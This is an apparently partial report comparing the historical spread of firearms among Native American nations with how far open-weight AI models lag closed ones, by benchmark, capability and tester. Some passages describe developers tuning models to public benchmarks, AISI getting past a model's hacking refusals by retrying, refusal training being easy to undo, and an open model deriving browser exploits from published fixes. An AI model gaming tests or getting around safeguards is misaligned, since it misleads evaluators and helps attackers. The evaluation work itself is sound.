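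The use lag was therefore about 26 to 32 years, and the Mohawk spent most of it without a willing seller. The French were allied with the Mohawk's enemies, and Dutch flintlocks became available only in the 1630s. After that, the Mohawk went from no guns to 300 in about eight years. They also tried to keep others from getting guns. According to Literary Hub's *Indigenous Agency*, they waylaid even Oneida and Onondaga traders, fellow members of the Iroquois League, who tried to reach the Dutch.

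### Why buyers wanted flintlocks

Native gunmen fought mostly from ambush, where a matchlock's burning cord could give them away. The flintlock needed no burning cord, so it suited them much better. Fabel (1992), reviewing Patrick Malone's *The Skulking Way of War*, notes that Native people in New England recognized this advantage much sooner than the colonists did.

Native buyers also wanted guns they could carry a long way. By the 1660s Dutch gunsmiths were apparently making muskets of about 7.5 pounds for them, when European guns often weighed as much as 16, according to Silverman. French makers later produced their own light gun to compete. In 1693 Iroquois leaders turned down a large gift of muskets from New York because they were too heavy, and the governor sent to London for 200 light ones. A serpent decoration that first appeared on Dutch trade muskets in the early seventeenth century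 stayed on guns for Native buyers for almost 300 years, according to the Juneau Empire's *New book explores how firearms changed Native America*.

### Were early guns better than bows?

*A most pernicious thing* (Given 1994) argued that Native weapons were superior to matchlock muskets and that Native dependence on the gun trade was a myth. Several reports from the period support the first point. The Eries could reportedly shoot eight or ten arrows in the time it took to load a musket. When Mohawk warriors surprised the two French hunters they later took to Trois-Rivières, one hunter aimed an arquebus at an attacker, but only the powder in the pan went off. Guns of the period were unreliable beyond about 50 yards.

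Silverman argues against historians who think that Native people valued guns mainly for their frightening noise and flash. He points to their use in close-range ambushes, sieges and hunting, according to a summary of the book that Holden (2016) posted as *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America*. Slow loading mattered little in an ambush, because the attackers fired one or two volleys and then charged with hatchets and clubs. A musket ball could pass through thickets that would deflect an arrow, could not be dodged, and carried roughly six times as much energy. Hunters also used guns on deer, where frightening the target would have been a disadvantage.

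Given's comparison was with matchlocks, while most of the guns in Silverman's account are flintlocks, so both could be right about the weapons. Silverman has the better case on dependence, because Native hunters and warriors kept buying powder for generations, long after the novelty of a first gun would have worn off.

It is harder to say how much guns contributed to particular victories. Silverman considers them critical to the Iroquois destruction of the Huron confederacy in 1648–49, as did the Jesuits who lived with the Hurons. But the Iroquois also attacked with armies of up to 1,000 men, and epidemics had already killed many Hurons. Later Iroquois failures support Silverman more strongly. In 1663 the Iroquois attacked the Susquehannocks and then the Sokokis, both of whom had built up their own stocks of guns, ending an Iroquois advantage that had lasted about 25 years. Both attacks failed,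 and the Iroquois suffered a hundred or more casualties in the second.

### Southern New England, 1620–1676

English settlers brought muskets to Plymouth, in Wampanoag country, in 1620. European ships had already visited this coast, so first contact was probably earlier. By the end of the 1620s some Native men were hunting with guns for the English trader Thomas Morton, who had shown them how much powder to use and which shot suited fowl or deer. Fabel quotes Plymouth's governor, William Bradford, complaining that Native people "became mad after" guns and would pay any price.

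Guns reached Native armies much more slowly. The Pequots, in what is now Connecticut, faced guns in a war with the Dutch in 1634 and developed tactics to reduce their effect, according to *Arms and armor of the Pequat War 1636 1637* (Naumec, 2023). When the English destroyed the main Pequot fort in 1637, Native fighters in the region had few if any firearms, according to *Skulking Way of War* (2010), a blog summary of Malone's book. By King Philip's War of 1675–76, when the Wampanoag and their allies fought the colonists, most had flintlocks. General use therefore came about 55 years after first contact, though most fighters may have had guns well before the war began.

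### How the sales bans failed

Colonial governments often banned gun sales to Native people, especially when a colony was new or at war, but they rarely controlled their own traders. Colonists also blamed one another for the trade. According to the Dutch journal, the first Mohawk guns came from the English, while English colonists in New England blamed foreigners. Fabel points out that English traders also sold guns because the prices were tempting, and that the colonists spread guns further by recruiting Native allies for their wars.

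When one colony banned gun sales, the trade usually just moved elsewhere. After the Dutch conquered New Sweden, on the Delaware River, in 1655, Swedish gunrunners switched from English suppliers to Dutch ones and kept selling to the Susquehannocks. Maryland had been resisting the Susquehannocks but decided it was safer and more profitable to arm them. The French at first sold guns only to Christian converts, but began selling to other Native people as well after the Iroquois destroyed the Hurons. In South Carolina, slave traders controlled the assembly, and the colony's owners accused them of banning gun sales and then enforcing the ban only against their competitors.

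One ban on gun sales did work for a time. The Dutch punished sales to the nations around Manhattan with death, and sellers there could not keep a deal secret, so those nations got no guns. According to the journal, translated in O'Callaghan's *Documents Relative to the Colonial History of New York*, the unarmed nations had to pay tribute to the Mohawk, who had once paid tribute to them. The writer thought the refusal to sell them guns greatly increased their hatred of the Dutch and helped provoke them to conspire against the colony.

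### What they could and could not make

Malone used objects from a burial ground to show that the Wampanoag cast shot, made the moulds for it, shaped gunflints and repaired guns. He also argues that Native people in New England shot better than the colonists, because English commoners generally could not hunt in England and had little military training. Fabel thinks he may overstate this, noting that four Plymouth colonists once killed enough fowl in a day to feed the settlement for almost a week.

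No Native nation is known to have made whole guns or gunpowder, and Silverman says none had the technology. Smiths in Japan and West Africa already knew how to forge iron, but the nations of eastern North America had not smelted it before Europeans arrived, so they had more to learn. These nations were also small, and smallpox may have cut the Mohawk from about 7,700 people to 2,800 in 1633–34.

As in West Africa, guns were cheap once sellers competed. In 1735 English traders in the Southeast charged ten deerskins for a gun. A hunter typically traded thirty to sixty skins a year, so a gun cost between a sixth and a third of a year's skins. With repairs, it could last for years.

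Native nations had to keep buying gunpowder. In 1716 the governor-general of New France recommended giving Native allies 600 guns, 40,000 pounds of powder and 60,000 pounds of lead every year. That is about 67 pounds of powder for each new gun, because the allies also needed powder for the guns they already owned. It would have been very difficult for them to make their own, since even England had long depended on imported saltpetre for its powder.

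### Did powder shortages decide wars?

The clearest case comes from Spanish Florida, where the Spanish gave few guns to the Native people in their missions. Between 1703 and 1705, Yamasee, Creek and Cherokee gunmen with English weapons overran the missions of Apalachee and Timucua and carried off more than a thousand captives. The governor reported that "for lack of munitions, my people were defeated". Apalachee refugees told the French in Louisiana much the same. The governor and the refugees may have been asking for weapons, which would have given them a reason to stress the shortage. Many of the defenders had no guns, so extra powder alone would not have saved them.

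Supply shortages contributed to the Native defeat in King Philip's War, but the evidence does not show that they decided it. Native gunmen had the upper hand for nine months and destroyed twelve towns. But the history blog Frontier Partisans points out that they were fighting their main supplier of arms, and England had taken New Netherland from the Dutch in 1664. In passages Friedemann reproduces, Silverman writes that the colonists now obeyed their own bans on arms sales as never before. Yet in the summary Holden posted, Silverman lists this war among those in which colonies struggled to cut off their enemies' supplies. The embargo was probably tighter than earlier ones but still leaky. Malone attributes the Native defeats in seventeenth-century New England to smaller numbers, fewer supplies, disunity and the colonists' fortified houses.

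Other nations lost wars despite having plenty of ammunition. When the Tuscaroras of North Carolina went to war in 1711, Virginia's governor thought they were better supplied than his own colony. The Tuscaroras lost their forts to large armies that included hundreds of Native allies of the English. Silverman attributes most Native defeats across the continent to hunger, exhaustion and attacks on civilians, along with disease and the large number of colonists.

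A good supply of arms could still prolong a war. *Shot through with Contradictions* (Silverman, 2018) argues that the Seminoles of Florida held out far longer in the Second Seminole War (1835–1842) than most Americans expected, and won important concessions, partly because they had several foreign suppliers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016), they paddled to Cuba for guns and melted down the lead linings of sugar plantation vats to make bullets.

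### The later West

The Lakota of the northern Plains were well armed when they surrendered. The Native force that defeated George Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876 probably had more guns than his soldiers, though it had made none of its own, according to Oxford University Press (2016). When the Lakota leader Crazy Horse surrendered the next year, his people turned in about 200 guns. (Silverman's counts are inconsistent and imply a total of either 195 or 228.) Many were as modern as the army's, and Crazy Horse himself handed over three Winchester repeating rifles. His people surrendered because the buffalo were disappearing and the cavalry kept attacking their camps.

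Coronado's expedition brought Spanish guns to the Southwest in 1540, but most Native nations there did not own many until the mid- to late nineteenth century. Silverman blames Spanish policy and a poor colonial economy, which left few guns to trade. The Comanches instead bought guns from the Wichitas, who had access to French, British and American traders along the Mississippi.

| Nation or region | First contact | Use lag | Time until many fighters had guns |
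|---|---|---|---|
| Eries | 1653 or earlier | about 6 years or more | not securely dated |
| Mohawk | 1609 | about 26–32 years | 34 years, for about 40% of fighters |
| Southern New England | 1620 or earlier | not securely dated | about 55 years or less, for most fighters |
| Southwest | 1540 | not securely dated | about 300 years or more |

None of these nations has a copying or production lag, because none is known to have made a gun.

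### Bargaining without a gun industry

A nation that could not make guns could bargain for them if it had more than one supplier. The Iroquois told the Dutch that charging for gun repairs was "unbrotherly", and in 1659 the Dutch responded by giving them 75 pounds of powder and 100 pounds of lead. By 1660 the Iroquois wanted free ammunition whenever they were at war. The Creeks, in the Southeast, traded with the English but let the French and Spanish build forts on the edges of their territory, so that no one power could threaten them by stopping trade.

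Silverman concludes that relying on foreign guns rarely put a nation at the mercy of a single colonial power, but his account of South Carolina shows that traders could still apply a lot of pressure. Many Native customers bought on credit, and when they fell behind, traders seized their property and even enslaved members of their communities. In 1715 the Yamasees, Lower Creeks, Cherokees and Catawbas killed nearly all of the hundred or so traders in their towns and attacked English settlements. The Cherokees were the first to break with the others, because they needed ammunition against the Iroquois and other enemies. That December they agreed to fight the Creeks, and Carolina reopened trade and sent them 200 muskets.

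## How many months behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

By most general measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 were about three to six months behind the best closed ones. On private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, they were eight to ten months behind. The figures differ because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

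### How Epoch AI computes its lag

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, covers models with scores on at least four benchmarks. A statistical procedure estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so results on hard benchmarks are stronger evidence of general ability. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

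For its latest general estimate, Epoch AI repeated one calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest score among those already out.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall lead.
3. Find the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
4. Count the days since then.

The average of these daily counts is the lag.

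The third step needs a rule for "significantly better" because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index many times, each time using a new set of benchmark results drawn at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed. If the open-weight model beats a past leader in at least 5% of the recalculated indexes, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up with that leader. Each comparison uses two scores from the same recalculation, so a redraw that raises or lowers all the scores together does not affect the result.

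An example needs the list of recent leaders, with their release dates and scores.

| Closed model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

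On 28 May the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60. Taken at face value, that score beats GPT-5's but not Gemini 3 Pro's. K2.6 would therefore have been the top model as late as 17 November, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the lag was 192 days, or 6.3 months.

The 5% rule gives a shorter lag. Suppose K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 8% of the recalculated indexes but beat GPT-5.3 Codex in only 3% (these percentages are invented). K2.6 would then count as level with the leader until 4 February, and the lag on 28 May would be 113 days, or 3.7 months.

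Over the whole period, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months under the 5% rule and six months under the strict rule, which takes scores at face value. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### How can 8 points equal four months?

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but eight and a half months separate them, compared with a lag of four months. The 5% rule explains some of this difference, but more of it comes from how long GPT-5 stayed in the lead.

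GPT-5 led for more than three months before Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. A hypothetical open-weight model 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on the day GPT-5.5 came out would have scored 150.22, just above GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release, it would have been eight and a half months behind. Epoch AI's method instead counts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above 150.22, which reduces the lag to about five months. The 5% rule shortens the lag further by letting the open-weight model tie with leaders that scored slightly higher.

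The later date makes sense for measuring how far ahead the closed developers are. The earlier date is better for measuring how long GPT-5 itself went unmatched, which is closer to the copying lag for guns, since that lag starts when the follower first encounters the gun it copies. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score 8.4 months after GPT-5 came out. If Kimi K2.5, which fell 1.8 points short in January, counts as a tie, the lag was 5.7 months. Four months may therefore be too short a figure to compare with a gun-copying lag.

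Small differences in score can change the measured lag by months, though, which is a good reason to allow ties. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. The strict rule therefore measures its lag from the day before GPT-5's release, which puts it eight months behind when it came out on 7 April 2026. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later, scored 1.66 points more than GLM-5.1 and was five months behind. The scores are not precise enough to support a three-month difference between these two models.

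But the 5% rule resolves uncertainty only in the follower's favor. A model that scores below an old leader in 94% of the recalculated indexes still counts as having caught up. Four months is therefore best read as the low end of the range these data allow, and six months as a fairer central estimate.

### The earlier estimates

In 2024, Epoch AI put open models about a year behind closed ones, according to TIME. Its researchers had compared hundreds of models released since 2018 by their benchmark results and the computing power used to train them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, which it rounded to three. The 2026 figure is four months. These figures do not show that the lag fell sharply and then rose slightly.

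The first two estimates overlap in time. The October 2025 average includes most of 2023 and 2024, when open models were supposedly a year behind, so the change of method must explain much of the apparent fall. The 2025 study used the index and counted statistical ties as matches. For instance, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

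The rise from three months to four is within the margin of error, since the 90% interval for the 2025 estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The 2025 study also averaged open models' delay in reaching each score level, while the 2026 study averaged over days. These methods can give different answers even from the same data.

The gap in score doesn't show a clear change either. It was 7 points in the 2025 study and 8 in the 2026 one, but the scale changed between them because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, the same two models were less than 3 points apart.

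### Why the lag grows between releases

Raschka gives the most recent general figures. He counts back from the release of a model's weights to the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which uses item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. This technique comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different tests. Raschka makes no allowance for ties, so his rule is closer to Epoch AI's strict test than to its main one.

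| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

These lags apply only on the day of release. After that, the leading model falls another day behind each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 64 days behind to 93.

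The lag therefore climbs slowly between open releases and drops suddenly at each new one. Suppose every new open leader arrives 64 days behind and stays the best for 90 days. The lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before dropping back, and its average would be 109. Someone who measured only on release days would report 64, the lowest point of each cycle. Raschka's release-day figures should therefore be lower than an average over every day, such as Epoch AI's, unless the choice of index or the treatment of ties offsets the difference.

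Ergo became the best American open-weight model when Amazon released its weights on 1 December, but it did not change the lag of open-weight models as a whole. It scored 323, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out nearly a month earlier, scored 337.

The gap in score follows a different pattern because it also jumps when a closed developer releases a better model. On 22 April 2026, two days after its release, Kimi K2.6 trailed the closed leader by 6.1 ECI points. GPT-5.5 Pro came out the next day, and the gap widened to 7.8 points. Under the strict rule, the lag in time grew by only one day, because the new model did not change the date on which the closed frontier had passed K2.6's level.

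### One model with four different lags

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Depending on the measure, the model was level with the closed frontier that day or well over a year behind it.

| Yardstick | Closed model that Llama caught up with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, ties allowed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | none |
| Raschka's method | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 71 days |
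| Epoch AI's 2024 study | First version of GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 16 months |
| SemiAnalysis's tests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 17 months |

The first row uses Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, in which Llama is two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close enough to count as a tie. Llama stayed level with the closed frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. GPT-4o in the second row is inferred from the dates, because OpenAI released it exactly 71 days before Llama came out.

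The last row comes from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They combined four benchmarks popular in 2023 and found that no open model they tested reached GPT-3.5 Turbo's score until Llama 3.1 405B did. They report that catch-up times have halved with each era of AI models and give 8.5 months for the second era, which implies about 17 months for the first. But they tested only a few models from each era, and Llama scored well above GPT-3.5 Turbo (86 against 75.7), so an open model they left out may well have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner.

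The 71-day and 16-month figures are consistent because closed models did not move far ahead of GPT-4 during the 16 months Llama took to match it. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent much of that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than more capable. An open developer could therefore take well over a year to match GPT-4 and still be only 71 days behind the best closed model at the time.

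The 16-month figure is the closer equivalent of the lag in copying guns. But it slightly overstates how long it took for anyone to catch up with GPT-4, because DeepSeek-V2 had done so two months earlier, if ties count.

The choice of test can double the measured lag, even when the closed model is the same. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, both by Raschka's measure and on several benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*. In the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 still scored 12.1 points below o1-preview. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

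### Public tests and private tests

*How far behind are open models*, which Ihle (2026) publicised in late May, is the main source for the longer lags. It draws on about 110 catch-up times from 17 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the study set a threshold at every 5% of the score and measured the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open model doing so. The lag was about four months longer on the eight private benchmarks than on the nine public ones.

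Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, which could make a catch-up time too long or too short. Ihle and his co-author used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which results were sound enough to keep, then overruled some of its decisions, always to include results it had rejected. The 110 catch-up times therefore depend partly on judgement, although the code and the reasons for these decisions are public.

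The study's main explanation for the difference is tuning to public tests. This can happen by accident, when a developer fails to remove published questions from the training data. A developer can also build many practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy when the benchmark is public. Either way, the model's score on that benchmark rises more than its general ability.

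Closed developers can also tune their models to benchmarks, so tuning explains the difference only if open developers do more of it. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American ones do, because they want to appear right behind the best closed models. But it also says that attributing their success to this would be naive, since their models are strong. Epoch AI likewise notes some evidence that open-weight models are more aggressively tuned to benchmarks, and warns that its own index may therefore understate the lag.

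Other differences between the two sets of tests could also lengthen the private lag:

- **Skills.** All three benchmarks that the study classes as tests of reasoning are private. Open models may be weaker at reasoning, whether or not the questions are secret.
- **Hosting.** To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies. These companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score.
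- **Leaks.** OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. Testers on another benchmark, ARC-AGI, send their questions to closed models through the developers' own services. Both arrangements could raise closed models' scores.

One result suggests that open models' high scores aren't limited to published questions. Vals AI tests models on private questions that experts wrote in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. According to Gradient's *open vs closed model gap revisited*, the open-weight Kimi K3 came third on Vals AI's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. However, one ranking doesn't show how many months behind K3 is, and Gradient is a company blog.

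Tuning is still the most likely main cause, since it explains why the lag is longer on private tests across different kinds of benchmark. But it probably doesn't explain the whole difference of about four months. The best estimate of the lag would use only WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's measure of task length, three private benchmarks for which a single group each ran every model under the same conditions.

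Ihle and his co-author suspect that the lag is even longer on real work, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even when they have never seen the questions. They call this speculation. Cloutier and colleagues give an anecdote consistent with it. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference partly to the better software Anthropic has built around its models.

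### Is the lag getting shorter?

Researchers disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. According to *How far behind are open models*, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then shrinking. In the tracker's data, collected in June 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

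The two accounts start on either side of a sudden drop in the lag. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart, but the trend falls if it starts from V3 and rises if it starts from R1. The tracker's peak may also be too high. Its index is built around today's hardest tests, on which older models all score so poorly that they are difficult to rank. The tracker matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, whereas Cloutier and colleagues match it with GPT-4o, which would make the lag about seven and a half months.

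Cloutier and colleagues have limited evidence for their claim that catch-up times halve with each era. They compare only three eras, and they chose the models that mark the start of each. For the current era, they report that Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Only the first is close to half of the previous era's 8.5 months. GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the team's own tests, and measured against GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

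Mozilla put the gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, well below Epoch AI's 8-point average for the start of the year. But Mozilla's figure is for a single day, a few weeks after Kimi K3's weights came out, when the gap was probably near a low point. Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover particular skills. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability.

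The evidence suggests that the lag on general indexes has fluctuated between roughly two and six months since early 2025, with no clear trend. Interconnects similarly describes a gap of about six months as "holding steady", and finds even that surprising because the leading American developers have far more resources and many people expected them to pull away.

Projecting a short trend forward is especially risky. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open-weight models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* drew a straight line through the lags on one benchmark and found that it reached zero around 3 December. The post also warned that a single benchmark does not fully measure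 the gap. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

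## Does the AI lag change with the capability tested or the rival chosen?

The lag changes with both, and it can depend just as much on who runs the test. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it was a few weeks behind the best closed models by its developer's account and nearly seven months behind on the hardest government test. Closed developers also trail one another. Anthropic took one and a half to four months to match OpenAI's best models of last winter and spring, and Google took about six to eight months.

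### Hacking skill

AISI's July 2026 study tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some suited to a security expert with over ten years' experience. The second was a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", a chain of 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

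AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag. V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had never led in hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than 7 months.

AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

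Two other estimates fall within AISI's range. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months comes from a version of its index that covers only hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Epoch AI's method tends to give a longer lag because it counted back from October, whereas AISI counted from each model's release.

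AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports gaps in score, not in months. One test, ExploitBench, scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

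Kimi K3 did better in "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models had done so six or seven times in ten.

The American developers' outer safeguards were switched off for these tests. That is the right way to compare ability, but it overstates the lead an ordinary customer of a closed model has over someone who downloads Kimi K3.

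### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the hacking lag as time for defenders to prepare. When a closed model gains a new hacking skill, defenders with access to that model can use the lag to find and fix the weaknesses it can exploit. Once an open-weight model catches up, people can run it on their own machines, where nobody can monitor or block them.

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched the April 2026 models between August and November. In mid-October they had not quite caught up. In Mantell and Stewart's figures, GLM-5.3 was two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview.

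An open-weight model can do serious damage before it matches the frontier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. In such cases, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users, however far open-weight models are behind the frontier.

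Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. In AISI's tests, one full attempt at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Lyptus found that letting GPT-5.3 Codex read and write five times as much text raised the length of hacking tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The length that leading models could complete was doubling every 5.7 months, so this gain equalled about ten months of progress. Open-weight models may gain less from longer runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled.

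Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but this gives defenders little extra time. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. People with the weights can often undo such training easily.

### One model, several abilities

GLM-5.2 is the best case for comparing abilities because several groups tested it. The table adds figures from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also reports the developer's claim about coding.

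| Ability | Tester | Closed model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Z.ai, its developer | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 1–2 |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Hacking, several tests | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Software engineering, unpublished test | CAISI | None named, but well below Claude Opus 4.6 | more than 4 |
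| All abilities combined | CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| Hacking, simulated attack | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 |

CAISI used the same statistical method for its aggregate hacking and overall figures, so they provide the cleanest comparison. It found GLM-5.2 two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The other differences in estimated lag depend as much on the test used as on the capability tested. For coding, the lags implied by Z.ai's claim and CAISI's unpublished test differ by at least two months. For hacking, the lags from AISI's two tests differ by almost three months.

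A test that is too easy can hide a lag completely. On one set of school math competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, and the three leading American models that CAISI tested scored between 97.1% and 100%.

Reading images may be a weak point for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months on a test of 60 photographs showing people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture. That is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability, but it comes from a single small test.

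### How far apart are the closed developers?

The next table shows how long Anthropic and Google took to beat the score of each model that led the ECI from December 2025 to June 2026. The dates and most of the scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Google's last three entries end on 13 October, when Google publicly released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166.

| Leading model | Released | Anthropic | Google |
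|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 days | 245 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 112 days | 189 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 96 days | 222 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 47 days | 173 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – | 126 days |

Anthropic got steadily faster at matching OpenAI and took the lead in June with Claude Fable 5. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.4 points of it, close enough to be a tie. If ties don't count, OpenAI needed more than two months to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in October with 169 points, and then Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 174 in November, according to Bogaart and colleagues. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2, but it came second to Fable 5.2 on a different index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has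 the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

By this strict count, Google was slower than a Chinese open-weight developer, whose Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.3 Codex's score on 16 July, four weeks before any Google model did. But Google's figures partly reflect what it chose to release. All its new Gemini models between March and August were from Flash, its line of smaller models.

The strict count is also sensitive to small differences in score. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex. In Epoch AI's May data it scored 0.7 points higher, so Google had caught up in 14 days. In the September data it scored 1.6 points lower, and Google's lag became 189 days. The models hadn't changed, but Epoch AI had recalculated the index. Given that uncertainty, Google was roughly level with OpenAI in February and then fell behind until the autumn.

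Which company leads also depends on the ability tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics when it first topped the general index. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### The gap between China and the United States

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model that led the ECI came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That average is twice the 3.5 months Epoch AI found for open-weight models over nearly the same period. One likely reason is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models of those years. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was more than three points behind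 it.

By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag were nearly the same. In its spring evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and its later report put GLM-5.2 six months behind. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored five points below Claude Fable 5 and was 4.4 months behind the frontier when it came out. These scores don't support Moonshot's claim, reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable.

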